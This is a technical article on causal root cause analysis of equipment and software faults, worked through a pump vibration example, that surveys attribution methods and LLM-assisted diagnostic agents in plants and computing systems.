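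Picking the most extreme reading without using the graph works for the pump, but it can fail elsewhere. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. Let Y = X + N, where X and N each have a standard deviation of 1. Someone sets X to 2, and N happens to be 1, so Y is 3. The standard deviation of Y is √2, so Y is 2.1 standard deviations from normal, while X is only 2. The effect is more extreme than its cause, but its value is not unusual given X, since N is 1 or more about 16% of the time. A better method has to compare each reading with the value expected from its causes.

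### Attributing the alarm to each variable's own noise

The noise terms make that comparison. Rearranging the pump's equations gives:

N_F = −4.2 + 0.8 × 5 = −0.2
N_T = 4.5 − 0.9 × 4.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.22
N_V = 3.0 − 0.7 × 4.5 = −0.15

The coolant flow is far from normal, but it is almost exactly what such a clogged strainer should produce. The same goes for the bearing temperature and the vibration, given their causes. Substituting each equation into the next expresses vibration in terms of the noise alone:

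V = 0.504S + 0.35A − 0.63N_F + 0.7N_T + N_V

| Source | Calculation | Share of V |
|---|---|---|
| Strainer | 0.504 × 5 | 2.52 |
| Hall air | 0.35 × 1 | 0.35 |
| Bearing temperature's own noise | 0.7 × 0.22 | 0.154 |
| Flow's own noise | −0.63 × −0.2 | 0.126 |
| Vibration's own noise | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Total | | 3.00 |

With a clean strainer and everything else as it was that day, V would have been 0.48 and the alarm would not have gone off. Correcting other variables would also have prevented the alarm. If an operator had forced the flow back to normal with a booster pump, V would have been 0.354. Forcing the bearing temperature to normal would have brought V to −0.15. Checking whether a correction would have prevented the alarm can't single out a root cause, because every variable between the strainer and the alarm passes that test.

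A slightly different question identifies the root cause: would the alarm still sound if one variable's own behaviour had been normal? If the strainer stays clogged but the flow responds to it in the ordinary way (N_F = 0), V drops only to 2.874 and the alarm still sounds. Doing the same for the bearing temperature gives 2.846, and a normal hall temperature gives 2.65. Only the strainer's own behaviour makes the difference, which is why the working definition of a root cause requires a variable's *own* behaviour to have departed from normal.

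Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, turn this question into a general method, which is available in DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal inference. The table above is a simpler, linear version. It divides up the size of the vibration, while Budhathoki and colleagues divide up how improbable the vibration was. They first define an outlier score:

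score(x) = −log P{τ(X) ≥ τ(x)}

Here τ is any measure of how extreme a reading is, such as its distance from the average. If one normal reading in 1,000 is at least as extreme as this one, the score is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9.

Next, take a set I of noise terms and replace their values with random draws from their normal ranges, leaving the other noise terms as they were that day. Let p(I) be the probability that the vibration is still at least as extreme as observed. The contribution of noise term j is then:

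C(j | I) = log [ p(I) / p(I ∪ {j}) ]

If drawing a normal value for the strainer makes the extreme vibration much rarer, the strainer's contribution is large. The answer depends on which noise terms were already random, so the method averages over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it is a way to share a group's winnings among its members:

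φ(j) = Σ C(j | I) / [ n × (n−1 choose |I|) ], summed over every set I that leaves out j

There are n noise terms, and |I| is the number of them in I. The contributions add up exactly to the outlier score. Some contributions can be negative, like that of vibration's own noise in the table.

In an example adapted from Budhathoki and colleagues, a bearing overheats only if the strainer is clogged and the backup cooling line is shut. The strainer is clogged one day in 100, the line is shut one day in two, and the two are independent. Overheating therefore happens one day in 200, which gives it a score of log 200, or 5.3. The strainer's share is log 100, or 4.6, and the line's is log 2, or 0.7. Either cleaning the strainer or opening the line would have prevented the overheating, but the method assigns most of the blame to the clogged strainer because it is rarer. That is a reasonable answer to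 "what went wrong today?", but a maintenance planner might still do better to leave the backup line open.

### Where the attribution can go wrong

Noise attribution needs equations as well as the arrows of a causal graph, and a plant usually fits those equations to data from ordinary days. Okati and colleagues point out that explaining an outlier means using the equations where data are scarce. If the pump's records cover only S between −1 and 1, the prediction at S = 5 is an extrapolation. If the strainer restricts flow more sharply once it is nearly blocked, the flow would be lower than the linear equation predicts, and the method would count the shortfall as the flow's own noise.

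The outlier score has a similar limit. A score estimated from k records can't exceed log k, because no reading can look rarer than one in k. A large fault can push several variables to that maximum at once, so they all get the same score. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reports how much this affects a method that ranks variables without a graph. The method ranked the true cause first in 68% of cases with plain z-scores (distance from the average, in standard deviations), but in 13–14% with scores based on tail probabilities.

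Some faults lie in how one variable affects another, not in any variable's own noise. If scale builds up in the bearing's cooling passage, each unit of lost flow heats the bearing more than it used to, so the fault is in the causal graph's arrow from flow to temperature. The standard method would attribute it to the bearing temperature's own noise, which at least points to the right part of the machine. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) gives the arrows noise terms too, so that part of a fault can be attributed to a connection.

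Small faults are also hard to find. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) tested Shapley attribution on simulated data and concluded that it may miss the cause when the fault is smaller than the ordinary noise.

The computation needed for the exact average grows quickly with the number of noise terms. With the pump's five terms, it involves 16 sets of noise terms for each one. With 20 terms, it involves over 500,000 for each. Budhathoki and colleagues get exact answers within minutes for up to tens of variables and suggest sampling the orders for more variables. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) replaces the average with an integral along a path from normal noise values to the observed ones.

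Engineers can sometimes take the equations from known physics instead of fitting them to data. Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to high river flows at a gauge in England, just downstream of where three rivers meet. Weather affects all three rivers, and a regression would have absorbed the effect of that hidden common cause. Because water runs downhill, they could instead set the flow at the gauge equal to the sum of the three upstream flows plus whatever joins in between. The method then traced a peak on 16 March 2019 almost entirely to the upstream rivers. Nobody knows the true shares, so the result can be checked only for plausibility. Industrial plants have similar mass and heat balances, which an engineer can check more easily than a fitted coefficient.

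### Scoring whole paths

The noise split gives a source but no route. Dawoud and Talupula (2025), in *ProRCA*, extend DoWhy to return whole paths from the symptom back to a cause. Each variable first gets a node score:

node score = 0.7 × average conditional anomaly score + 0.3 × largest noise contribution

The conditional anomaly score measures how unexpected a reading is given the variable's causes, and the noise contribution comes from an attribution like the one above. A depth-first search then starts at the symptom, follows one branch upstream as far as it can, backs up and tries the next. It keeps a path if the variable at the far end scores at least 0.8 and every variable in between scores at least 0.56. Finally it ranks the paths it has kept:

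significance = 0.7 × average noise contribution at the far end + 0.3 × average correlation along the path

The correlation is between the noise contributions of neighbouring variables, ignoring its sign.

Both parts of the node score measure how far a variable departs from what its causes predict, and in a clean cascade the variables in the middle hardly depart at all. The pump's flow and bearing temperature have noise of only −0.2 and 0.22. The search could therefore drop the true path because the flow responded to the clogged strainer as expected. The lower threshold for middle variables makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The correlation term is also odd, since the underlying model assumes independent noise terms and there is no obvious reason why a true path should score high on it.

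Dawoud and Talupula tested ProRCA on a simulated year of fashion sales with four injected faults, such as a pricing error and a spike in delivery costs. They gave it the true causal graph, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform in a plant where the graph is uncertain. A technician could compare a path from ProRCA with the piping drawing, but would have nothing on the shop floor to compare its significance score with.

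### A wrong arrow or a second fault

So far the graph has been correct. If the arrow from strainer to flow is deleted, the flow has no causes left in the graph, so its whole deviation of −4.2 counts as its own noise. Its share of the vibration rises from 0.126 to 2.646, and the strainer's share falls to zero. The upstream walk also stops at the flow. A technician sent to look for a half-closed valve may well find the strainer anyway, because it is on the same pipe.

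Deleting the arrow from flow to bearing temperature does more harm. The bearing temperature's own noise becomes 4.0 and its share 2.8, so both methods identify the bearing as the cause. Reversing that arrow leads to the same diagnosis, because it also means the flow is no longer upstream of the vibration. In all these cases the shares still add up to exactly 3.0, so the user can't detect the error by checking the total.

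Budhathoki and colleagues measured the effect of missing arrows by deleting 10%, 20% and 40% of them at random from 1,000 simulated graphs. The rankings got worse at each step, though never worse than a ranking by raw z-score. They warn against generalising from this, and they are right to, because the arrows missing from a plant's graph are more likely to be the ones no drawing shows, such as those from the electricity supply, and so aren't random.

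A reversed arrow in a causal graph can sometimes make one fault look like two. Okati and colleagues consider two linked variables, X and Y, with anomaly scores of 10 and 5. If X causes Y, a single fault in X explains both scores. If the graph wrongly shows Y causing X, the explanation requires one fault to raise Y to 5 and another to raise X from 5 to 10, each with a probability of at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Since most incidents have one cause, a diagnosis of two unrelated, simultaneous faults is a reason to recheck the arrow between the two variables.

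But faults sometimes coincide, and then the upstream walk fails. Suppose the bearing's lubrication breaks down in the same week as the strainer clogs, so that N_T is 3 instead of 0.22. T rises to 7.28 and V to 4.946. The walk reaches the bearing temperature, finds that one of its causes, the low flow, is abnormal, and moves on to the strainer, the only fault it reports. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) identifies the method's main failure as ruling out a variable whenever any one of its causes is abnormal. The technician cleans the strainer, but V drops only to about 2.4 and the alarm keeps sounding.

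The noise split handles this case better, giving 2.52 for the strainer and 2.1 for the bearing. But both faults now fail the counterfactual test, because fixing either one alone leaves V above 2 and so would not "have prevented" the alarm. Fixing both brings V down to 0.326. When two faults are each enough to trigger the alarm, the definition of a root cause works only if you apply it to the pair.

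### When only part of the graph is known

Causal graphs learned from data often leave the direction of some links unknown. Ikram, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, work out how many more statistical tests are needed to find a root cause when these directions are missing.

The search starts with a complete causal graph and assumes a single root cause. Each test compares one variable's readings before and after the failure. If the readings haven't changed, the test rules out that variable and everything upstream of it, because a fault upstream would have changed them. If they have changed, the root cause is that variable or something upstream of it. For the pump, you could test the flow first. It has changed, which leaves only the flow and the strainer. The strainer has changed too, and nothing lies upstream of it, so two tests are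 enough to identify it as the root cause.

In the worst case, the number of tests grows in proportion to

log₂ n + d × log₁₊d n

where n is the number of variables and d is the largest number of direct causes that any of them has. No method that uses only tests of this kind can do better, apart from a constant factor. For 1,000 variables with at most two direct causes each, the formula gives about 23.

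When the graph is only partly known and there may be several root causes, the guaranteed maximum rises to n tests, one per variable. Each test checks whether the failure still makes a difference to a variable after accounting for all of that variable's *possible* direct causes. For 1,000 variables, the missing arrowheads raise the maximum from a few dozen tests to 1,000, which a computer can run quickly but is too many for a person to follow one by one.

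The shorter search is also fragile. In simulations in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, its accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, because one wrong test permanently rules out the true cause. The method with one test per variable ranked the true cause first 78% of the time on graphs of 100 variables, against 73% for a rival that used no graph learned in advance. On four real outages of a commercial software application, one version of the one-test-per-variable method ranked the true cause first twice, fifth once and seventh once. Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu later developed a Bayesian method for partly known graphs in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery*, because earlier methods tended to need the full graph or a lot of data from after the failure.

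Feedback loops also limit how precisely a fault can be traced. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows that when a strong fault spreads through a linear system with loops, a shortlist of possible root causes can be found without knowing the causal graph. The list contains the true root causes and any of their direct causes on the same loop. If a controller opens a coolant valve whenever the bearing warms up, a fault in the flow would put both the flow and the valve on the list. Someone then has to inspect the valve, but that is a fair result for a plant and probably reflects the uncertainty better than naming a single cause.

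### EvoCause: correcting the graph from past diagnoses

Plants and networks also have records of old incidents whose cause an expert has already identified, which none of these methods use. *EvoCause* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) uses them to repair the graph for alarms in telecommunication networks. Each node is a type of alarm, and an arrow means that one alarm can trigger another.

Diagnosis itself is very simple. Take the alarms that sounded in this incident, keep only the arrows between them, and report every alarm that has no arrow coming in. All the effort goes into improving the graph beforehand:

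1. An ordinary causal discovery algorithm, such as PC, learns a first graph from past alarms.
2. The software diagnoses a batch of 20 old incidents with the current graph and compares the results with the experts' labels.
3. A language model sees the mismatches, the graph and the results of recent edits, and proposes arrows to add, remove or reverse.
4. Ordinary code checks that the alarms exist and that the edits create no cycle. If they do create one, it rejects the whole proposal.
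5. The software scores the new graph on all the labelled incidents, and at the end it keeps the best graph it has seen.

The language model plays no part in diagnosing new incidents. Every diagnosis follows from specific arrows, and each arrow comes either from the discovery algorithm or from a recorded edit. An operator who doubts a diagnosis can therefore find the arrow responsible and see where it came from. Operators can check much less when a model writes a fresh explanation each time.

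In a dataset of 10,922 incidents from a mobile network in Jakarta, the graph that PC learned gave exactly the right set of root causes for 54% of test incidents, compared with 62% for a random ordering of the alarms. The edited graph did so for 90%. When Zan and colleagues replaced the alarm names with meaningless codes, the edited graph was still right for 82%, so most of the improvement came from the experts' labels and a smaller part from what the language model could infer from the names.

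A recorded arrow can still be false. An expert's label identifies which alarm came first, but not how the trouble spread. Suppose the pump had alarms for the strainer, flow, temperature and vibration, and an engineer had labelled the strainer as the root cause. A graph with an arrow from the strainer directly to each of the other three would match that label as well as the true chain does, but it would show a technician the wrong route from the cause to the other alarms. Zan and colleagues acknowledge that labels generally fit many graphs, and their network data include no true graph for comparison. On simulated networks, where the true graph is known, the edits raised the share of exact diagnoses from 18% to 27%, but the F1 score for the arrows rose only from 0.65 to 0.69.

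Plants would also struggle to supply the labels, because few of their recorded faults have a known cause. The Jakarta experiment used nearly 900 labelled incidents for the edits alone.

### How often the methods find the right cause

There are few results from physical plants, and those available are poor. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LEMMA-RCA*, tested five methods on a water treatment testbed with 51 sensors and a water distribution testbed with 123 sensors and actuators. The table shows the best precision any method achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1.

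| Testbed | Top suggestion | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment | 0.188 | 0.344 | 0.688 |
| Water distribution | 0.143 | 0.550 | 0.714 |

A technician who checked the first item on the list would be wrong more than four times in five. The top ten are more useful, since ten random picks out of 51 would include a given cause only about 20% of the time. Zheng and colleagues blame the low scores on brief faults that were close together. They also ran every method on its default settings, and several were designed for software. A graph drawn by engineers might help a good deal, as one did for the lathe, but these figures can't show how much.

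Software offers far more test cases, and people usually rank methods by their average score over several applications. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) tested 16 methods on 11 software systems and compared the published methods in pairs. When one method's average lead was larger than the amount by which the lead varied between systems, it held on every system in 14 of 15 cases. When the lead was smaller than that, it reversed on at least one system in 6 of 8 cases. Rankings normally leave out this variation, so readers can't tell which of the two situations applies.

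One of their comparisons bears directly on the methods above. PetShop is a benchmark built on a simulated online pet shop, with four patterns of traffic. The upstream walk beat the Shapley attribution on all four:

| PetShop traffic | Upstream walk | Shapley noise attribution |
|---|---|---|
| High (26 faults) | 38% | 31% |
| Low (26 faults) | 58% | 15% |
| First time-varying pattern (8 faults) | 63% | 13% |
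| Second time-varying pattern (8 faults) | 88% | 25% |

The tests covered few faults, and a simple correlation method did even better on average. But in simulations by Okati and colleagues, the walk and the Shapley method were both among the best. The results probably differ because simulated data come from the kind of equations that noise attribution assumes, which real software doesn't follow as closely. Real plants probably don't either. Frontline users may therefore lose little or no accuracy by using the method they can repeat by hand.

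Changes in the data can matter more than the choice of method. The method BARO ranked the true cause first in 74% of cases in a test shop's first set of recordings, but in only 14% in the second. The second set included disk activity, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 77 of 90 cases, whatever the fault was. A plant that adds a batch of new sensors could see a similar drop in accuracy.

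Hu and colleagues also found that one method had stopped working after an update to a library it depends on. In all 30 cases they tried, it returned the variables in the order of the input file's columns, with no error message. An engineer can catch this particular failure by shuffling the columns and running the diagnosis again.

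## How an AI agent investigates a fault and records its diagnosis

The upstream walk and noise attribution both start from a finished table of readings and a causal graph. An industrial AI agent also has to decide which readings to fetch, read the old work orders, choose a way of tracing the fault, and turn the result into something a technician can act on. A language model or a fixed algorithm can do each of these jobs. An engineer who reruns a fixed algorithm on the same readings should get the same answer, and can read the code if the answer looks strange. A language model may answer differently the second time, and its code won't explain either answer.

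### From the alarm to the proposed action

The pump's vibration alarm follows a fixed rule, but working out when the trouble began is harder. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, where the time on a fault report can be several minutes late. A keyword search collects possible errors from the logs. A language model then picks the last moment of normal operation and the first error, and an engineer can look up both. A mistake in this choice affects every later step. For example, if the agent looks only at the pump's readings from the day of the alarm, the coolant flow looks steady because it is low all day.

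The next step is a plan, which a language model usually writes. For the pump, the plan might be to compare the flow with the bearing temperature, search the work orders for the strainer and the bearing, and look up the bearing's temperature limit in the manual. The user can check the plan mainly for missing steps.

The agent then calls its tools, whose design affects how much of the analysis anyone can repeat. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) sorts tools into levels. At the lowest level, the agent writes its own programs to select data and compute statistics. One level up, it has six fixed functions that return readings, averages and local dependencies, but don't score anomalies or rank causes. A reviewer can repeat a fixed-function step knowing only the function's name and inputs, but has to read each program the agent writes. For example, a program that averages the pump's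 flow over a whole year would hide the recent fall.

*EviRCA* (2026), which concerns faults in software services, goes further by using fixed code to detect the anomalies and extract the evidence, leaving only the final reasoning to the language model. This is cheaper and more consistent than letting a model explore the raw data, but the code extracts only the kinds of evidence its designer anticipated. If it collected only readings that had crossed an alarm limit, it would miss the pump's coolant flow, which has no alarm.

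Maintenance records and manuals are mostly text, so a language model has to interpret them even when ordinary search software finds them. For instance, it has to work out whether "strainer clogged again" refers to this pump and whether anyone cleaned the strainer afterwards.

The language model usually proposes the hypotheses too, and a hint can steer it. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) separates hints from measurements in its prompts for diagnosing faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Code computes how far each reading is from its average over 50 normal runs, and the prompt lists the results as evidence. Any prior opinion about the case goes under a separate heading, labeled "not itself physical evidence". Such labels let a reviewer tell hints from measurements, but they can't guarantee that the model gives a hint the right weight.

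Most of an agent's tests are further queries. If the strainer caused the fault, the flow should have fallen before the bearing warmed up, and the agent can check that in the sensor history. Cleaning the strainer would be a real intervention, but a technician has to do it. Some systems add a digital twin, a simulation that follows the real equipment. In *AgenticTwin* (2026), language-model agents reason from evidence produced by a twin and an anomaly classifier, but the system was tested on weather-sensor readings with artificial anomalies. A plant should label simulated results as such, because the twin may contain the same mistakes as the causal graph.

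Finally, the language model writes the diagnosis and proposes an action, such as switching to the standby pump and opening the strainer. This is the part the frontline user reads, and it is often the hardest to reproduce.

### CausalPulse at Bosch

*CausalPulse* (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with CausalTrace, describes an assistant that Bosch is installing at an oxygen sensor plant in Anderson, South Carolina. Robots at the plant grind each sensor in 12 steps. About 4% of the sensors are scrapped, which costs roughly $15 million a year.

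CausalPulse consists of separate programs that the paper calls agents, though most of them run fixed code or a trained detector:

| Step | What does the work | Time on Bosch data |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the steps | Language model (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | Not listed separately |
| Clean the data | Fixed code | 15 s |
| Detect the anomaly | Threshold rules or a trained detector | 5 s |
| Learn the causal graph | Greedy equivalence search (GES) with expert rules | 12 s |
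| Trace the root cause | ProRCA, the path-scoring method | 21 s |
| Revise the plan after each step | Language model | Not listed separately |
| Suggest what to do next | Fixed rules | Not listed separately |

The language model reads the user's question and lists the agents needed to answer it. After each step, it decides whether to change the plan. For example, it drops the root-cause step if the detector finds nothing abnormal. The language model therefore affects whether a diagnosis takes place, but ProRCA identifies the root cause. An engineer who doubts the result can rerun the graph learning and tracing without the language model.

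The expert rules use the order of the grinding steps. A setting, such as the grinding depth in step 3, may affect only measurements taken at that step or later, and a measurement may affect only later measurements. The software discards every arrow that breaks these rules. The rules remove much of the uncertainty about direction that GES alone leaves, and a line worker who knows the order of the steps can check them.

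The rules may also exclude a real cause. The robots can repeat a grind after an anomaly, with different tolerance limits. A bad measurement can therefore lead to a new grind, possibly with new settings, but the rules forbid any arrow from a measurement to a setting. ProRCA could then identify the new settings as the root cause and miss the measurement that prompted them.

A whole diagnosis took about 53 seconds on the Bosch data and 60 seconds on data from the model-rocket line used to test CausalTrace, which is fast enough for an operator with minutes to decide. But Shyalika and colleagues used only five variables in these runs, which they timed on a laptop, and the Bosch data have 26. They report that the time grows roughly linearly with the number of variables. If it grew in strict proportion, a diagnosis using all 26 would take between four and five minutes.

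CausalPulse's headline success rates are 98.73% on the Bosch data and 98.0% on the rocket data. The published counts add up to 542 successes in 550 checks for Bosch and 539 in 550 for the rocket line. These checks test whether CausalPulse chose the expected steps, called the right tools, reused earlier results when it could, and passed work between its agents correctly. They don't test whether it named the right cause.

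Shyalika and colleagues separately report root-cause accuracy on the Bosch data. ProRCA's top-ranked variable was a true cause in 44% of anomalies. The top two included at least one true cause in 65% of anomalies, and the top three did in 73%. Including lower-ranked variables did not raise this figure, so the list contained no true cause in about 27% of anomalies. On average, 46% of the variables ProRCA named were true causes, and it found 40% of the true causes. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.39.

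Even these figures depend on an odd definition of a true cause. The researchers inspected each anomaly and labelled the "immediate variables changed" at that moment as its causes. In their published examples, these are grinding depths and angles, which could well be causes, but someone or something may have changed them in response to an earlier problem. The definition would fail badly on the pump, because the strainer had been clogging for weeks and nothing about it changed when the alarm sounded. A method that identified the strainer would be marked wrong, and one that picked out the hall air, which had warmed up that afternoon, might be marked right. The real accuracy on the Bosch line could be higher or lower than 44%.

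### Fixed queries in two gas power plants

A gas turbine's controller automatically shuts the turbine down, or "trips" it, when certain conditions hold. Finding which condition caused a trip can take a senior engineer hours. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant from GE Vernova that two plants now use for this work. It runs on a server inside the plant because site rules prohibit sending the data outside.

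The first prototype used a vision model to read the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF. The results for single pages looked plausible, but over the whole document only 51% of the connections the model extracted were correct. About 65% of the pages weren't diagrams, and the model lost connections that ran from one page to the next. The team then asked the plant's control engineers where the PDF came from, and learned that the engineering software could export the same logic as a table. Loading the table took under 10 seconds, while processing the PDF took 3.1 hours on four high-end processors.

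The second prototype gave a language-model agent a set of tools for searching the resulting graph. The final version instead has eight fixed types of query, such as "trace upstream from this signal". Simple rules pick the query type, and a language model does so only when the rules fail. Fixed code then retrieves the evidence, and the model explains it. Fu and Gabriel compared the two versions on 40 questions, asking each one three times:

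| | Agent with tools | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correct by a language model | 85% | 94% |
| Median time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Overlap in retrieved evidence between runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

An overlap of 1.0 means the same question always returned the same evidence. With the fixed version, an engineer who repeats the night shift's question the next morning should see what the operator saw, unless someone has updated the graph. The agent made as many as 31 searches for a question and sometimes answered without searching. The questions came from templates built around a single alarm, so they suited the fixed queries. An agent might do better on questions that nobody anticipated.

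The design also gives the exported table precedence over the PDF on how the controller is wired. When engineers change the control logic, they rebuild the graph from a new export rather than mixing old and new records. The graph shows which conditions could cause a trip, but identifying the actual cause requires measurements from the time of the trip.

In a real trip from October 2025, the trip signal depended on the expression (A+D)\*~B\*C, where + means "or", \* means "and" and ~ means "not". A was a signal that a valve was out of position, and D kept the trip signal on once it had started. The graph therefore showed the valve as one possible cause. The plant's records then showed that the controller had lowered the commanded position from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved. Someone would have to inspect the valve to find out why, because the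 control logic doesn't cover what happens inside it.

The language model can't change the evidence graph that users see, but its explanation can still be wrong. In the published answer about this trip, the model describes signal C, named L14HT, as a "high-temperature condition". In the standard numbering of protective devices in power plants, 14 denotes an underspeed device, so the signal probably concerns speed. A user who trusted the explanation might look for a temperature fault, but could catch the error by finding the signal's real name in the graph and looking it up.

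### Counter-evidence and the reporter's theory

The power-plant assistant works because its questions are predictable. Faults in driverless-truck software are much less predictable, and Seegers and colleagues leave more of the reasoning to language models. Their early version, a single agent, often adopted the theory of whoever reported the fault or settled on the first explanation that fitted.

The solution separates the symptoms in the report from the reporter's theory. Most of the analysts, which are separate sessions of a language model, receive only a neutral description of the symptoms. One analyst also receives the theory and has to look for evidence for and against it. In the pump example, this would stop an operator's remark that "the bearing's gone again" from influencing every analyst.

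The analyst records each hypothesis in a fixed form. The form must include one causal statement that evidence could disprove, the supporting evidence and its sources, predictions, the causal links between events, open questions, and at least one entry for counter-evidence. Code rejects a form that doesn't meet these requirements. But the analyst may write that it found no counter-evidence, and code can't check how hard it looked. Requiring the analyst to include the queries behind that entry would help, because a reviewer could then see what it had searched for.

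In one incident, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a forbidden drop. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. But the software searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so the brief excess had switched the search off. A single agent with the same tools as the new system followed the reporter's theory in all three of its hypotheses. In the new system, an analyst that knew about the excess speed but not the theory found the real fault. In another incident, only the analyst that had seen the reporter's theory found the correct explanation, so deleting such theories would also have been a mistake.

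The new system included the faulty file in its top three hypotheses in 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for the single agent. Its median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. With so few incidents, a difference of two could be due to chance.

Hypotheses rank higher when several analysts arrive at them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because the analysts share a language model and a summary of the evidence, and can therefore make the same mistake. The rule also lowered the correct explanation of the ramp incident to third place, because only one analyst had found it. The scores are also unreliable for comparing hypotheses from different incidents. Across all 36 hypotheses, they had almost no correlation (0.02) with two human experts' ratings of correctness.

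The two experts, who knew how each fault had been fixed, disagreed about the system's hypotheses. One accepted a top-three hypothesis in 9 of the 12 incidents and the other in only 4. They agreed more about the timelines of events that the system produces before it forms any hypothesis. In 8 incidents, both thought the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area, and in two of those neither accepted any of the hypotheses. A timeline is also easier for a technician to check than a hypothesis, because each entry has a time and a source.

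### Records that allow for an unfinished diagnosis

An agent that must always name a cause will do so even when the evidence is poor. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets a diagnosis end in one of four states: resolved, provisionally resolved, needing more evidence, or stalled. A stalled case still lists the best hypothesis so far, the alternatives, the conflicts between them, and what to check next.

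The system records its work as a graph. A piece of evidence, such as a stretch of sensor readings, supports a finding, such as "flow fell before the bearing warmed". Findings support or contradict hypotheses. Each hypothesis also comes with claims to check, and language-model agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The score of a hypothesis is:

score = number of "supports" judgements − number of "contradicts" judgements

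Suppose the strainer hypothesis has two claims and the agents find evidence supporting both, so the hypothesis scores 2. A hypothesis of failed lubrication also has two claims, but the evidence contradicts one and is insufficient to judge the other, so that hypothesis scores −1. A technician can follow this arithmetic and look up the readings behind each judgement.

However, the total depends on how the agents word the claims. If they split one of the claims about the strainer into two, its score rises to 3 without any new evidence. An "insufficient" judgement doesn't change the score, but it still counts towards the share of claims the agents have assessed, which the system uses to decide whether a case is resolved. Averaging the score over the claims would at least remove the advantage of having more of them.

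Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents in computer systems and compared it with a version that kept no such record. JustDiag scored higher on its final answers (57.7 versus 51.0) and on its process (50.5 versus 44.0), but it took an average of 457 seconds per incident, versus 316. It left slightly more cases open, but still marked 61 of the 66 as resolved. That looks too confident given an average answer score of 57.7, so a plant shouldn't skip the inspection just because JustDiag marks a case as resolved.

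Diviner, which Meta uses for faults in its computing infrastructure, has stricter rules about what counts as evidence. It stores every observation with its source, the time range of the query, the step that requested it and whether the query worked (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If a valid search for lubrication faults finds none, that counts against a lubrication fault, but only for the machine and dates searched. If the search times out or the user lacks permission, the result doesn't count as evidence either way. Without this rule, an agent could easily mistake a failed search for one that found no faults.

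In Diviner, an agent may use past incidents to form a hypothesis but may support it only with current evidence. For example, it couldn't cite last spring's record of a clogged strainer as proof that the strainer has clogged again, and would have to check the current flow readings.

Diviner marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved. A second agent compares the proposed conclusion with the stored evidence and sends unsupported claims back for another check. If time runs out, Diviner reports its findings so far and lists the gaps. It can still help by ruling out one branch or recommending the next test.

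Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta scored, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It averaged 80% on a separate score for how well the cited evidence supported its claims. An agent can evidently support its claims well and still miss the cause, for instance because it never ran the query that would have revealed it. The median investigation took about 15 minutes, which is too slow for an operator responding to an alarm but fine for a technician. Incidents in which staff used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, but Meta did not assign incidents at random, so other differences may explain part of the reduction.

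### A diagnosis record for the pump

A frontline user needs some of these details in one place, but the full execution log, which holds an agent's messages, tool calls, results and actions, is too long to read during a shift. The shorter record below could link to entries in that log. Its readings are the deviations from normal used earlier to trace the pump fault, and its sensor tags, dates and version numbers are made up.

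| Field | Entry for the pump | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Vibration (VT-101) at 3.0 at 14:10 on 14 July; alarm limit 2.0 | Code |
| Period examined | From 2 June, the last day with normal readings, to the alarm | Code suggests dates, language model chooses |
| Other readings at 14:10 | Strainer pressure drop (PDT-104) 5; coolant flow (FT-103) −4.2; bearing temperature (TT-102) 4.5; hall air (TT-105) 1 | Code |
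| Suspected root cause | Clogged strainer, which accounts for 2.52 of the 3.0 | Code |
| Origin of each causal link | Strainer to flow and flow to bearing: piping diagram, revision 7. Hall air to bearing: engineer's judgement. Bearing to vibration: learned from data, approved by an engineer in March | Code, from the stored graph |
| Alternatives rejected | Hall air: at normal temperature, vibration would still be 2.65. Half-closed valve: flow is only 0.2 below what the strainer explains. Failing bearing: temperature is only 0.22 above what flow and hall air explain | Code calculates, language model words it |
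| Evidence against | A work order closed on 13 July records the strainer as cleaned, but the pressure drop did not fall afterwards | Language model finds it, code links to the work order |
| What is missing | The search for lubrication records timed out. The graph leaves out the power supply | Code for the search, engineer for the graph |
| Proposed action and prediction | Switch to the standby pump and clean the strainer, but leave the bearing. Under the same conditions, vibration should fall to about 0.5. If it stays above 2, look for a second fault | Language model proposes, code predicts, operator decides |
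| Status | Provisional until someone opens the strainer | Fixed rule |
| Software versions | Causal graph 12; tracing library 3.1; language model and prompt of 1 July | Code |

The entry for evidence against the diagnosis is probably the most useful one to a technician. The record shows that the pressure reading and the work order disagree. The sensor could also be at fault, but opening the strainer will resolve the conflict.

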